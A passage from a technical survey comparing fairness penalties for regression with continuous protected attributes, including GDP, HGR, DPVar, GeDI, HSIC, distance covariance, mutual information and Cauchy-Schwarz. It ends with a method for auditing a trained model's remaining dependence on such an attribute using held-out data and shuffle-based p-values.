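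Scale also matters during training, because a model can halve its GDP by moving every prediction halfway towards the average. If a later step stretches the predictions back out, the original gaps return.

Giuliani and colleagues object that rescaling a prediction can reduce discrimination in practice but leaves HGR unchanged. They also describe outcomes whose spread grows with the protected attribute while the average stays the same. If a third, ethically harmless factor explains the growing spread, the modeller may care only about the averages, but HGR can't measure differences in averages separately from differences in spread.

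Petrulionyte and colleagues give the example of job recommendations, where demographic groups may differ in how much they value remote work, flexible hours or a short commute. Requiring the same distribution of recommendations for every group could make the advice less useful to everyone, whereas requiring only equal average salaries would leave room for these preferences. However, a group can also reach an equal average by receiving some of the best offers and some of the worst, which weakens this argument.

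### Comparing GDP and HGR penalties

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues used the kernel estimate of GDP as a training penalty and compared it with several others. The protected attribute was age in the Adult data and the share of black residents in the Communities and Crime data. They varied λ and plotted prediction error against GDP, averaging over five runs.

The kernel penalty had the best trade-off on both data sets. On the Adult data, it was more than 1% more accurate than the other methods when GDP was below 0.02. On the crime data, it reduced the mean absolute error by more than 2%. Penalties based on bands, or on age split into two groups, did worse. Jiang and colleagues also found the HGR penalty and adversarial training unstable, and a larger λ did not always reduce bias. They saw the same instability when predicting the field of work of users in a social network, with age as the protected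 attribute.

This comparison is weak evidence against HGR as a training target, for two reasons. First, the penalty that Jiang and colleagues call HGR is the χ² upper bound, whose gradient can be very steep when dependence is strong. They did not test direct minimisation with an adversary, which *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* had proposed in 2019. Second, they scored every method by the kernel estimate of GDP, which their own penalty minimises. A penalty on full independence gives up accuracy to remove differences in spread, which GDP does not measure.

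The evidence of instability is also weaker for HGR than for adversarial training, because the paper's training curves show wide swings for adversarial training but do not include the HGR penalty.

Jiang and colleagues conclude from a theorem that adversarial training implicitly minimises GDP, but the theorem is too weak to show this. When the predictions and S both lie between 0 and 1, it bounds GDP above by 1 minus the average error of the best adversary's guess at S. An adversary that always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so the bound is at least 0.5 for every model. GDP can't exceed 0.5 on this scale anyway, so training can never make the bound informative.

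Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2025) later scored the same models by both measures in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*. They proposed a method that repeatedly finds and removes the direction in the data that best predicts the protected attribute. They compared two versions of it with a network trained on the χ² penalty and with an older method that penalises dependence in kernel regression. They used the crime data and two census tasks from Montana, with age as the attribute.

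| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Crime | Under strong penalties, the χ² network and the older kernel method had the best HGR, but the margin was much smaller on GDP. Under weak penalties, one version of the new method was slightly ahead, mainly on GDP. |
| Income | The same version of the new method was generally best, especially on GDP. Both kernel-regression methods beat the χ² network, even on HGR. |
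| Commuting time | Most methods predicted no better than the average commuting time, even without a penalty. |

Störck and colleagues call the results "quite heterogeneous". The χ² network did not consistently perform best, even when HGR was the evaluation metric. They used the network design from the original 2019 experiments, which may not suit these data, though a larger network did no better.

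Neither study tested the newer HGR penalties. Giuliani and Lombardi compared their polynomial penalties only with a neural HGR penalty.

### DPVar and its two solvers

In July 2026, Petrulionyte and colleagues proposed training directly on

MSE(Ŷ, Y) + λ · DPVar.

DPVar and GDP are both zero exactly when mean demographic parity holds, but they measure departures from it differently. If half the customers pay 40 euros more than the other half, GDP and √DPVar are both 20 euros. If 1% of customers pay 1,000 euros more than everyone else, GDP is still about 20 euros, but √DPVar is about 100. DPVar therefore does more to protect a small group from a large gap.

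During training, m(s) is unknown and changes whenever the predictor changes, so Petrulionyte and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network, h, which predicts Ŷ from S. The h that minimises the average of (Ŷ − h(S))² is m(s), so fitting h is an ordinary regression. The result is a bilevel problem, in which the solution of one optimisation enters the objective of another. Each training step updates h several times, then updates the predictor once. The two solvers differ in how they calculate the predictor's update.

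Functional bilevel optimisation (FBO) uses a formula for the gradient:

2 E[(Ŷ − Y) · ∂Ŷ] + 2λ E[(h(S) − E[h(S)]) · ∂Ŷ],

where ∂Ŷ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the predictor's parameters. A general bilevel method would have to invert a matrix of second derivatives with one row for each parameter of h, and for a large network that matrix may have no inverse. Petrulionyte and colleagues avoid this by treating h as a function instead of a list of parameters. The second derivative of the squared error is then simply 2, and no matrix is needed.

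In the earlier batch of four drivers, the average quotes at ages 25, 45 and 65 are 300, 400 and 500 euros, and the overall average is 400. The DPVar penalty contributes −50λ to the gradient for the 25-year-old, 50λ for the 65-year-old and 0 for both 45-year-olds. Gradient descent therefore raises the youngest driver's quote and lowers the oldest driver's. The HGR penalty also pushed the two 45-year-olds' quotes further apart, which the DPVar penalty does not do.

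Iterative differentiation (ITD) takes a few further training steps on h and calculates how each would have changed if the predictor had been slightly different. This needs more time and memory than FBO, and stopping after a few steps makes the gradient approximate.

Both solvers fit h on half of the training data and measure prediction error on the other half, so they learn to predict the outcome from half as many examples as a method with a simple penalty.

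#### A test with a known answer

Petrulionyte and colleagues first used simulated data with two features. The average of the first feature varies with the protected attribute in a wave with no linear trend. The second feature has the same average at every value of the attribute, but its spread varies. The outcome depends strongly on the second feature, so a model must drop the first feature and keep the second to predict well under mean demographic parity.

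Their formulas show that full independence would raise the error much more. The best linear model has an MSE of 0.03. Dropping the first feature raises the MSE to 1.01. Full independence requires a linear model to drop both features and predict the average for everyone, with an MSE of 6.01. A non-linear model can do better by using only the sign of the second feature, which is independent of the attribute, but its MSE is still about 3.4. The gap between the two requirements will rarely be this large in real data, since the simulation puts most of the useful information into a feature for which only the spread depends on the attribute.

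FBO came close to the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range of DPVar. ITD moved in the same direction but covered less of the range. The four competing methods did not follow the best trade-off, and two of them missed the wave entirely because they detect only linear dependence.

#### Twenty-one data sets

The main benchmark uses 21 of 105 public regression tasks. Petrulionyte and colleagues kept a task only if a reference model could predict the outcome reasonably well, the protected attributes explained at least 10% of the variance in the model's predictions, and removing the explained part noticeably raised the MSE.

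For each task, an automatic rule chose 3 to 20 numerical features as the protected attributes. These features were related to the outcome and had proxies among the remaining features, but they were not personal characteristics. The benchmark therefore tests whether the methods can handle several continuous attributes at once, but not whether they reduce discrimination in any real application.

Each method had to keep DPVar below a tight, medium or loose limit. Among the methods that met the limit, the one with the lowest test error won. Over 11 repetitions, ITD won most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the tight and loose limits, and a version of GDP narrowly beat it at the medium limit. Win rates do not measure how large the differences in error were.

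The published GDP estimator evaluates m(s) on a grid with 18 values per attribute. With ten attributes, the grid would have 18¹⁰ points, about 3.6 trillion, and storing the coordinates for a batch of 200 would take about 29 petabytes. GDP*, a version of GDP, therefore compresses the attributes into two combinations before computing the score, so it can miss differences that those combinations do not capture. Averaging over the people in the batch would avoid the grid, but in ten dimensions few people are similar enough for a kernel average to be reliable.

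The other baselines were a penalty on linear predictability (R²), adversarial training, and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is a general measure of dependence, but the benchmark used a form that detects only linear dependence. The benchmark did not include an HGR penalty, so it cannot show whether a penalty on average predictions reduces accuracy less than an HGR penalty does, which is the comparison needed to choose between them.

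#### Ten demographic variables and crime

The last test used the Communities and Crime data with ten protected attributes: four percentages for race and ethnicity, four for age, the share of foreign-born residents and the share with limited English. Petrulionyte and colleagues removed these variables and others closely tied to them, then trained models on the remaining 72 features, using five random splits of the data.

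FBO, ITD and HSIC had the best trade-offs over most of the range. The R² penalty reached the lowest DPVar but lost much more accuracy. GDP* was competitive when the limit on DPVar was loose but could not reach low DPVar.

The table compares FBO and ITD with GDP* on the combined score MSE + w · DPVar, where w is the weight on DPVar. Negative numbers mean the new method did better than GDP*, and the brackets show on how many of the five splits it did so.

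| w | FBO minus GDP* | ITD minus GDP* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.010 (2) | +0.011 (1) |
| 0.5 | −0.036 (4) | −0.023 (4) |
| 2 | −0.143 (5) | −0.124 (5) |
| 10 | −0.025 (4) | +0.641 (0) |

At w = 2, FBO had a lower MSE and a lower DPVar, the two parts of the score. At w = 10, ITD did much worse than GDP*. ITD chose the largest available penalty weight in every split, which suggests that the range of weights was too narrow for it. Petrulionyte and colleagues caution that the five splits reuse the same 1,994 communities, so even five wins out of five would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

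The median training time was 9 seconds for FBO, 47 for ITD and 111 for GDP*. HSIC took 0.6 seconds, because its linear model has an exact solution. On the one data set with real demographic attributes, a simple linear method was about as good as the two new solvers and far faster. The solvers are more useful when average predictions vary with the attribute in a way that a straight line misses, as in the simulation.

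### Generalized Disparate Impact

Giuliani and colleagues proposed Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI) in 2023. Besides the two objections already described, they wanted to avoid the tendency of HGR to reach 1 on finite samples. GeDI transforms only the protected attribute, and the modeller chooses the functions in advance, for example S, S² and S³. The calculation is a linear regression of the prediction on these functions:

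Ŷ ≈ constant + β₁S + β₂S² + … + β_k S^k.

GeDI is the sum of the absolute coefficients, |β₁| + … + |β_k|. With k = 1, it is the absolute slope of a straight line fitted to price against age. For a protected attribute coded 0 and 1, it is the gap between the two groups' average prices. In the example with young and older drivers, GeDI is 300 euros and GDP is 96 euros. GeDI would be 300 euros for any share of young drivers.

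If m(s) is flat, GeDI is 0 for any choice of functions. But a GeDI of 0 means only that the predictions are uncorrelated with the chosen functions. For the U-shaped tariff, GeDI is 0 with k = 1 and positive with k = 2.

The value of GeDI also depends on how the modeller codes age. If S is age in years, the tariff is 900 − 20S + 0.2S², and GeDI with k = 2 is 20.2. If S is age minus 50, the tariff is 400 + 0.2S² and GeDI is 0.2. If S is age in decades, GeDI is 220. All three values come from the same prices, so a limit on GeDI is meaningful only if the coding of age is fixed too. GDP, DPVar and HGR are the same under all three codings.

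GeDI lets the modeller limit each coefficient separately. For example, an insurer could set β₂ and all higher coefficients to 0, which would allow prices to rise or fall steadily with age but not along a curve. Giuliani and colleagues call this the fine-grained version, and they call the limit on the sum of coefficients the coarse version. Both limits can be written as linear conditions on the predictions, so an exact solver can also make the smallest changes to the training outcomes that meet them.

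They tested GeDI on the Adult and crime data, limiting it to 20% of the linear GeDI in the original data. The results below are for the continuous attributes, using a network trained with the coarse penalty on five powers of the attribute. The GeDI values are relative to the original data, so the limit is 0.20.

| | Crime, share of black residents | Adult, age |
|---|---|---|
| GeDI without penalty, held-out data | 1.78 | 4.12 |
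| GeDI with penalty, training data | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| GeDI with penalty, held-out data | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Performance without penalty | R² 0.58 | 83% accuracy |
| Performance with penalty | R² 0.45 | 83% accuracy |

On the crime data, the network met the limit almost exactly in training but exceeded it by a factor of five on new communities. On the Adult data, it exceeded the limit even in training, although GeDI fell by more than three quarters with no loss of accuracy. The crime results improved when Giuliani and colleagues replaced the continuous attribute with a binary one for race and used k = 1. GeDI was then 0.10 in training and 0.24 on held-out data, with the same R² of 0.45. Five coefficients are harder to estimate than one, particularly from fewer than 2,000 communities.

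Giuliani and colleagues also computed the KDE estimate of HGR for all their models. GeDI and HGR tended to rise and fall together, but with wide scatter. They concluded that GeDI is a valid fairness measure and not redundant. The scatter is expected from the examples above, since GeDI ignores differences in spread and HGR ignores scale. They suggested that HGR could also use functions that the modeller chooses, and Giuliani and Lombardi's polynomial estimator later did this for both variables.

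## Other dependence measures used as penalties

The D in MSE + λ · D(Ŷ, S) can be any measure of dependence that changes smoothly with the predictions, and several are easier to compute than HGR. Two small portfolios based on earlier examples show how they differ. In the U-shaped portfolio, drivers aged 20, 50 and 80 are equally common and pay 580, 400 and 580 euros. In the split-price portfolio, half the drivers are 20 and pay 260 or 660 euros with equal probability, and the other half are 50 and pay 460. HGR is 1 in both, because age determines the price in the U-shaped portfolio and the price determines age in the split-price one.

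### Squared correlation and explained variance

The squared Pearson correlation, ρ², is the penalty that takes the least computation. It needs no inner optimisation and works well on mini-batches. If price and age are independent, ρ² averages 1/(n − 1), or 0.005 for 200 drivers. But ρ² is 0 in both portfolios. In their 2025 paper on several protected attributes, Lee and colleagues object that linear penalties also fail to detect interactions between attributes.

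Explained variance is the share of the variance in prices that the average price at each age accounts for:

Var(m(S)) / Var(Ŷ).

This is DPVar divided by the variance of the predictions, so a model cannot lower it just by shrinking its prices towards the average. As the previous section showed, it applies the best transformation to age but leaves the price untransformed, so it detects the U-shaped prices and misses the split ones.

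Lee and colleagues use explained variance to score models, not to train them. Training against it would require estimating the conditional mean m(s) at every step. With ten age bands and a batch of 200, the explained variance would average 9/199, or about 0.045, even if prices were independent of age.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares drivers in pairs. A kernel gives each pair a similarity, usually the Gaussian exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the difference between the two drivers' values. Let K hold the pairs' similarities in price and L their similarities in age. The calculation uses three averages:

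- a is the average of K · L over all pairs.
- b is the average of K multiplied by the average of L.
- c multiplies each driver's mean similarity in price to everyone by their mean similarity in age, then averages over drivers.

The estimate is then

HSIC = a + b − 2c.

If price and age are independent, the three averages are equal in the population and HSIC is 0. If drivers with similar prices tend to have similar ages, a is larger. In the U-shaped portfolio, if σ is chosen so that ages 30 years apart and prices 180 euros apart each have a similarity of one half, then a is 0.458, b is 0.443, c is 0.4375 and HSIC is 0.026.

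With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is 0 only under independence. With linear kernels, which multiply the two values, it is the squared covariance, so it is 0 in both portfolios. Petrulionyte and colleagues used the linear form in their benchmark, but the method they adapted also has a nonlinear version, with a Gaussian kernel on the attributes and a linear one on the prediction. This version is 0 exactly when m(s) is constant, so it penalises violations of mean demographic parity and would detect the U-shaped prices.

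HSIC needs no adversary. *Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems* (2019) notes that HSIC and distance correlation have explicit formulas, whereas Rényi correlation and mutual information are solutions of optimisation problems. HSIC is computed over pairs of examples, and a graphics card easily handles the 40,000 pairs in a batch of 200.

The simple estimate is slightly too high because it compares each driver with themselves. If the average similarity is one half for both price and age, independent data give an estimate of about 0.00125 for a batch of 200. A corrected version gives unbiased estimates and gradients. The KDE-based χ² penalty lacks this advantage.

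HSIC gives little weight to rare or narrow patterns. In the earlier example where one driver in a thousand has an age and a price that nobody else has, HGR is 1, but HSIC is a few millionths. This protects training from unusual customers, but it also lets a model overcharge a small age group with almost no increase in HSIC. Shrinking all the prices lowers HSIC too if σ is fixed. A common remedy is to reset σ to the median difference between pairs.

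*FairSplit* (2026), a method for fair classification, includes a bound that converts HSIC into a gap between groups. With two groups, linear kernels on the prediction and one indicator variable per group, the gap in average predictions is

√(HSIC/2) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of one group. If a fifth of drivers are young, the gap is 4.4 times √HSIC, and if 1% are young, it is 71 times √HSIC. For more groups the constant depends on the shares of the two rarest. Cutting age into ever finer groups makes those shares vanish and the constant grow without limit, so the bound says nothing useful about continuous age. The inequality between GDP and HGR in the previous section has no such constant.

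### Distance covariance

Distance covariance replaces similarities with distances. Compute the difference in price between every pair of drivers, subtract the two drivers' average differences from everyone, and add back the overall average. Call the result A, and call the same calculation for age B. Then

dCov² = average of A · B over all pairs.

Like HSIC with Gaussian kernels, squared distance covariance (dCov²) is 0 only under independence, but it has no bandwidth to choose. For price and age, it is in euros times years, so halving the spread of prices halves the penalty. Dividing it by the geometric mean of dCov² for price with itself and for age with itself gives the squared distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1.

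*A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) treats dCov and HSIC as members of one family, and dCov² is four times the HSIC with the kernel ½(|x| + |y| − |x − y|). Its main result is that, under mild conditions on the kernel, estimates in this family are close to their true values for a whole class of functions at once. This matters because training searches for the predictor with the lowest estimated dependence, and a guarantee for one fixed predictor would not cover the predictor it finds.

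Lee and colleagues train neural networks with the unbiased estimator of dCov². Its computation grows with the square of the sample size, while that of an earlier kernel method, which also handles several attributes of mixed types, grows with the cube. The estimate can be negative, but they found that with large samples it fell only slightly below 0 and did not disturb training. *Fairness via Independence* (2024) writes the distance-covariance estimate in matrix form so that computers can process it in parallel, and covers a conditional version.

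Lee and colleagues favor distance-based measures mainly because they can handle several attributes at once. Suppose women under 50 and men over 50 pay 500 euros, everyone else pays 300, and the four groups are equally large. The price is independent of gender and independent of age, yet gender and age together determine it. A penalty that adds up a separate dCov² for each attribute does not detect this problem, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering.

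Lee and colleagues consider two remedies. The first, joint distance covariance, measures all dependence among the prediction and the attributes, including that between the attributes themselves. If age and marital status are related, that part never reaches 0, and they warn that training can become unstable at large λ. Their own alternative is the distance covariance between the prediction and a single vector containing all the attributes, which can reach 0. The modeller should first put the attributes on a common scale, because otherwise a 30-year age difference would far outweigh a difference in gender coded 0 and 1.

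They illustrate the problem with the COMPAS reoffending data. A penalty on ethnicity, coded as Caucasian or non-Caucasian, narrowed the gap between those two groups but left gaps between men and women and among the non-Caucasian groups. A penalty on all the attributes together brought the averages close for every group and combination. The attributes are categorical and the outcome is yes-or-no, so the example does not test continuous attributes such as age or continuous outcomes such as price.

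Lee and colleagues also say that the HGR penalty works for only one attribute. That is true of the KDE version as Mary and colleagues used it, but the neural version can take several inputs, as the experiments with latitude and longitude showed.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average logarithm of the density ratio that χ² also uses:

I(Ŷ; S) = E[ log( p(Ŷ, S) / (p(Ŷ) p(S)) ) ].

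Mutual information is 0 only under independence. For jointly Gaussian variables with correlation r, it equals −½ log(1 − r²), which is 0.83 at r = 0.9 and 1.96 at r = 0.99, compared with 4.26 and 49 for the χ² divergence. Its slope with respect to HGR² is about five times as large at r = 0.9 as under weak dependence, compared with 28 times for χ², so a single penalty weight λ works better throughout training. If age determines a continuous price exactly, mutual information is infinite.

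The difficulty is estimation. Kong and colleagues explain why a natural shortcut fails when S is continuous. To estimate the distribution of predictions at age 40, one can take all the drivers and give more weight to those near 40. Measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this weighted list and the unweighted one gives

Σ wⱼ log((n − 1) wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the weight of driver j. The predictions have dropped out of the formula, so every model would get the same score.

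The remaining options are to estimate densities, group values into bands, or train a neural estimator in an inner loop, as the 2020 regression experiments did. Banding can make independent variables look dependent in small batches. With 200 drivers, a ten-by-ten table of independent prices and ages gives an average estimated mutual information of about 0.2 nats, half the χ² excess calculated earlier.

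### An adversary that predicts the attribute

The older adversarial approach, in which a single network a guesses age from the price, has this objective:

minimise over the model, maximise over a: MSE(Ŷ, Y) − λ · E[(S − a(Ŷ))²].

The best guess of a driver's age S from the predicted price Ŷ is the average age among drivers who pay that price, and its mean squared error is Var(S) − Var(E[S | Ŷ]). A model trained to keep its own error low and this error high therefore minimises MSE + λ · Var(E[S | Ŷ]), apart from a constant. Divided by Var(S), this penalty is explained variance with price and age swapped. It misses the U-shaped prices, as Grari and colleagues' proof implies, but detects the split prices, which explained variance misses.

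The blind spot comes from the squared error rather than from the use of an adversary. If S is a set of groups and the adversary predicts a probability for each one, its lowest possible log loss is the entropy of S given the price. This is lower than the entropy of S by exactly the mutual information I(Ŷ; S). An adversary that predicted the whole distribution of age, rather than only its average, would also penalise mutual information.

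Existing software mostly handles categorical attributes. The public benchmark code that *fairret* (2023) uses for comparison includes an HSIC penalty, a mutual-information penalty and an adversary, but each handles only a single categorical attribute. The adversary takes the network's last hidden layer as input instead of its prediction. In the *fairret* experiments, a small adversary with one hidden layer of 32 units gave the most stable results of the several designs tried.

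### The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, from December 2025, compares the distributions of predictions in two groups, with densities p and q, by

D = −log( (∫pq)² / (∫p² · ∫q²) ).

The fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between the two densities, so D is 0 only when they are the same. Kernel averages over pairs of people estimate all three integrals, so no adversary is needed.

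The theoretical argument for the penalty relies on a proof that, for Gaussian distributions, the divergence D never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the paper presents as a tighter bound. But the proof uses half of D. If both groups' prices have a standard deviation of 150 euros and their averages are 300 and 600 euros, D and the Kullback-Leibler divergence are both 2. If the first group's standard deviation is 50 euros instead, D is 4.1, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the first group from the second is 2.7. Halving D has the same effect on training as halving λ, so it does not control the gap between groups more tightly.

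For several protected attributes, the paper suggests comparing the joint distribution of prediction and attributes with the distribution under independence. Applied to price and age, with Gaussian kernels, this gives

log a + log b − 2 log c,

where a, b and c are the same three averages that HSIC uses. The cost per batch is therefore similar. The logarithms make the estimate biased on small batches, and there is no simple correction like the one for HSIC. They also make the result independent of the overall size of the similarities.

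The table compares the measures on the two portfolios. The kernel widths give neighbouring ages and neighbouring prices a similarity of one half.

| Measure | U-shaped prices | Split prices | Inner optimisation | On mini-batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0 | 0 | None | Very little bias |
| Explained variance | 1 | 0 | Estimate of m(s) | Too high, more so with narrow bands |
| Adversary, as a share of Var(S) | 0 | 1 | Training a network | Learns across batches, can lag behind |
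| HSIC, Gaussian kernels | 0.026 | 0.033 | None | Unbiased version available |
| Distance correlation | 0.56 | 0.67 | None | dCov² has an unbiased version |
| Mutual information | 0.64 | 0.69 | Density estimate or network | Too high with bands |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 0.059 | 0.068 | None | Biased by the logarithms |

### A comparison on the Adult data

The appendix of the Cauchy-Schwarz paper reports one of the few experiments that includes HGR, distance covariance and a mutual-information penalty. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. All methods used the same network, data splits and tuning procedure. The parity gap is the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions, and the opportunity gap is the same difference among people who earn more than $50,000. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

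| Penalty | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 90.8 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Gap in average predictions | 82.4 | 86.9 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| HGR, neural estimator | 80.1 | 84.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3 | 85.4 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 87.3 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information (prejudice remover) | 81.8 | 85.4 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3 | 90.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
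| Adversary | 81.6 | 83.1 | 16.3 | 14.2 |

About 75% of people in the data earn less than 50,000 dollars, so a model that always predicted this would be 75% accurate. The HGR penalty removed about half of the network's accuracy gain over that baseline, and the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty removed about a fifth. The HGR model was less accurate than the HSIC model and had a larger parity gap. The paper attributes this to the neural estimator, which makes training noisy and sensitive to its settings. The adversary did worst, with a parity gap that was no smaller than with no penalty and varied by 7.5 points between runs.

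The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty stands out for its small opportunity gap, which a demographic-parity penalty does not target. Its parity gap was smaller than HSIC's, but by less than the variation between runs, and larger than those of two other penalties. Across the four tabular data sets, with gender and race as attributes, the mutual-information and Cauchy-Schwarz penalties each had the smallest parity gap in four of the eight comparisons. The mutual-information results cover only one version of that penalty. The appendix describes a second, general-purpose estimator but gives no results for it.

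The table provides little evidence about how these penalties compare when the prediction and protected attribute are continuous, such as a price and an age. With two groups, every transformation g of gender is the same up to scale and sign, so computing HGR only requires a search over transformations of the prediction, and the difficulty of estimating dependence at each age does not arise. The outcome is a yes-or-no decision and both gaps compare rates, so matching the spread of predictions across groups does not improve a model's score. Each row also shows a single tuned setting rather than a full trade-off curve. The experiment is better evidence that neural HGR estimators are awkward to train than that HGR is the wrong target.

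### Integral probability metrics

Kong and colleagues designed their representation penalty, published in May 2025, for continuous attributes, for which they consider HGR too hard to estimate. The penalty averages an integral probability metric over ages. This metric is the largest difference in mean across a chosen family of functions.

The choice of family decides whether training needs an adversary. With most families, a computer would have to search for the best function separately for every person in the batch. Kong and colleagues chose functions defined by a kernel κ, for which the metric is called the maximum mean discrepancy and has an exact formula:

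(1/n) Σᵢ √( Σⱼ Σₖ Aᵢⱼ Aᵢₖ κ(Zⱼ, Zₖ) ).

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of person j in the average around person i's age, minus 1/(n − 1), and both inner sums leave out person i. If Z is the prediction itself and κ multiplies its two arguments, the square root becomes the distance between the average price near person i's age and the overall average, and the formula gives the kernel estimate of GDP. A Gaussian κ extends GDP from averages to whole distributions, and would detect the split prices. The direct matrix calculation takes about n³ operations, or 8 million for a batch of 200, which is more than HSIC needs.

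Kong and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks roughly like n^(−2/5), whatever the dimension of Z, because the smoothing applies only to age. The kernel estimate of GDP has the same rate. The proof assumes that the density of S never falls below some positive level, which is doubtful for drivers over 90. Like the proofs for GDP, it also assumes smoothness in S.

On 100 simulated data points where the true value was known, dividing the attribute into bands gave worse estimates than the kernel method. On tabular and graph data, Kong and colleagues report that their method gave better trade-offs between fairness and prediction than an HGR penalty, the GDP penalty and adapted versions of representation methods for categorical attributes. Their comparison did not include the polynomial version of the HGR penalty, which appeared in the same year.

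### Parity without a dependence penalty

Optimal-transport regression shifts each group's predictions onto one common distribution. This gives demographic parity with no λ to tune, but if the attribute is age, it must be divided into bands. Null-space projection, described in the previous section, also needs no penalty. Störck and colleagues extend it to kernel methods with a closed-form transformation of the kernel matrix.

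## Checking a trained model for remaining dependence

A penalty lowers one estimate of dependence on the training data. To find out whether the finished model's prices still depend on age, an auditor needs data and estimators that played no part in the training. The audit can go in this order:

1. Set some policies aside before training, and do not use them to choose λ or any other setting.
2. Measure the HGR between price and age on these policies with at least two estimators, including one that the model did not train against.
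3. Shuffle the ages among the policies many times and repeat each measurement, to learn what the estimators give when there is no dependence.
4. Plot the average and the spread of prices against age, and look for the ages that the model treats differently.
5. Compare the prediction error on the same policies with that of an unpenalised model and that of a single price for everyone.
6. Repeat the whole exercise on several random splits of the data.

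Lee and colleagues hold back 20% of the data. They train on 70% of the remainder with a range of λ values, choose λ on the other 30%, retrain on the full 80%, and evaluate once on the held-back 20%. An auditor who adjusts λ after seeing the test result would need a new test set.

Held-out data matter for this check because the predictor and the adversary are both fitted to the training sample. In Giuliani and Lombardi's violent crime experiment, the neural penalty met its limit of 0.30 on the training data but not on the held-out data.

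### Three estimates for the same model

In their 2020 experiments on the Communities and Crime data, Grari and colleagues evaluated each model on test data using three HGR estimators and FairQuant, their metric for comparing average predictions across bands of the sensitive attribute.

| Measure | No penalty | Neural HGR penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neural estimator | 0.732 | 0.356 |
| RDC | 0.731 | 0.171 |
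| KDE | 0.525 | 0.097 |
| FairQuant | 0.353 | 0.039 |

The first three rows are estimates of the same coefficient. A regulator with a limit of 0.2 would approve the penalised model if it used RDC or the KDE, but reject it if it used the neural estimator. Without the penalty, RDC and the neural estimator gave almost the same value, so they diverged only when the dependence became weak.

Each test set had about 399 communities. At that size, Silverman's rule gives the KDE a bandwidth of 0.37 standard deviations, which blurs the dependence, while neural networks can fit chance patterns. Polynomials of degree 5 would typically give an HGR between 0.11 and 0.25 even if the predictions were independent of the attribute, according to the formula in the section on searching for transformations. Scores of 0.097 and 0.171 are therefore hard to distinguish from zero without a baseline for each estimator,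 which the paper does not give. Grari and colleagues warn that none of the measures is fully reliable, since they are only estimates and the models being compared train against them.

An estimator that searches a limited family of transformations gives a lower bound on HGR. When two such estimators disagree on data that neither used for fitting, the higher value is therefore usually closer to the truth.

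*Lancaster correlation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2023) describes a simple second estimator. It converts each variable to ranks and then to the values that a normal distribution would have at those ranks. It then computes the correlation between these values and the correlation between their squares, and takes the larger in absolute value. The result never exceeds the true HGR and has confidence intervals, which are not readily available for HGR itself. On 10,000 points from a mixture of normal distributions with an HGR of 0.25, it gave 0.238, whereas the alternating conditional expectations algorithm found only the linear part of the dependence and gave 0.155.

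### The shuffled baseline

Shuffling the ages among drivers while keeping the prices fixed breaks any link between age and price but preserves the distribution of each. If age and price were already independent, shuffling doesn't change the distribution of the data, so the real score should look like one of the shuffled scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this reasoning works for any measure of dependence.

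With B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If the model's predictions are independent of age, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the sample size. *A likelihood-based coefficient for biomedical independence testing* (2026) proves that this holds exactly even when the estimator searches for its own best bandwidth. The guarantee requires repeating the search on every shuffle. Fitting f and g once on the real data and then applying them to shuffled ages would make the baseline too low, because only the real score would benefit from the search.

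Full repetition is fast for RDC but slow for neural networks. An auditor can reduce the problem by fitting the networks on one half of the held-out policies, measuring the correlation on the other half, and then swapping the halves. If the model's predictions are independent of the protected attribute, the measured correlations then average about zero.

Testing for equalised odds requires a different shuffle, because this criterion allows prices to vary with age to the extent that claims do. Shuffling age across all drivers would break the link between age and claims as well as the link between age and price. If the outcome takes few distinct values, the auditor can instead shuffle ages within groups of drivers who have the same number of claims.

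A p-value does not measure how strong the dependence is. Lee and colleagues point out that even a trivial dependence becomes statistically significant in a large sample, and they advise against using p-values to choose λ because the penalty could be heavier than necessary. An audit should therefore report the score, the baseline and the p-value together.

### FairQuant

FairQuant divides the data into 50 equal-sized groups along the protected attribute and averages the gap between each group's mean prediction and the overall mean. It does not involve f or g, but it is a binned estimate of GDP, so it too misses differences in spread.

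With 399 communities, each group has only about eight, and the average of eight predictions varies by chance. If the predictions have a standard deviation of σ within groups, the average distance between a group's mean and the overall mean is about 0.8 · σ/√8, or 0.28σ, even with no dependence. Since FairQuant is only 0.039, σ can hardly be more than 0.14. The outcome seems to have a standard deviation of about 1, so the penalised model probably gave nearly the same prediction for every community. Shrinking the predictions' spread lowers FairQuant but not HGR, which would help explain why FairQuant fell to a ninth of its original value while the neural HGR only halved.

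The same upward bias affects many scores that compare groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that on one real data set, differences between groups were significant before correction but not after. The bias also depends on the number of groups, so scores from different groupings are not comparable, as *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) warns. The report describes a simple correction for the variance of the group averages, which subtracts the average squared standard error and sets any negative result to zero.

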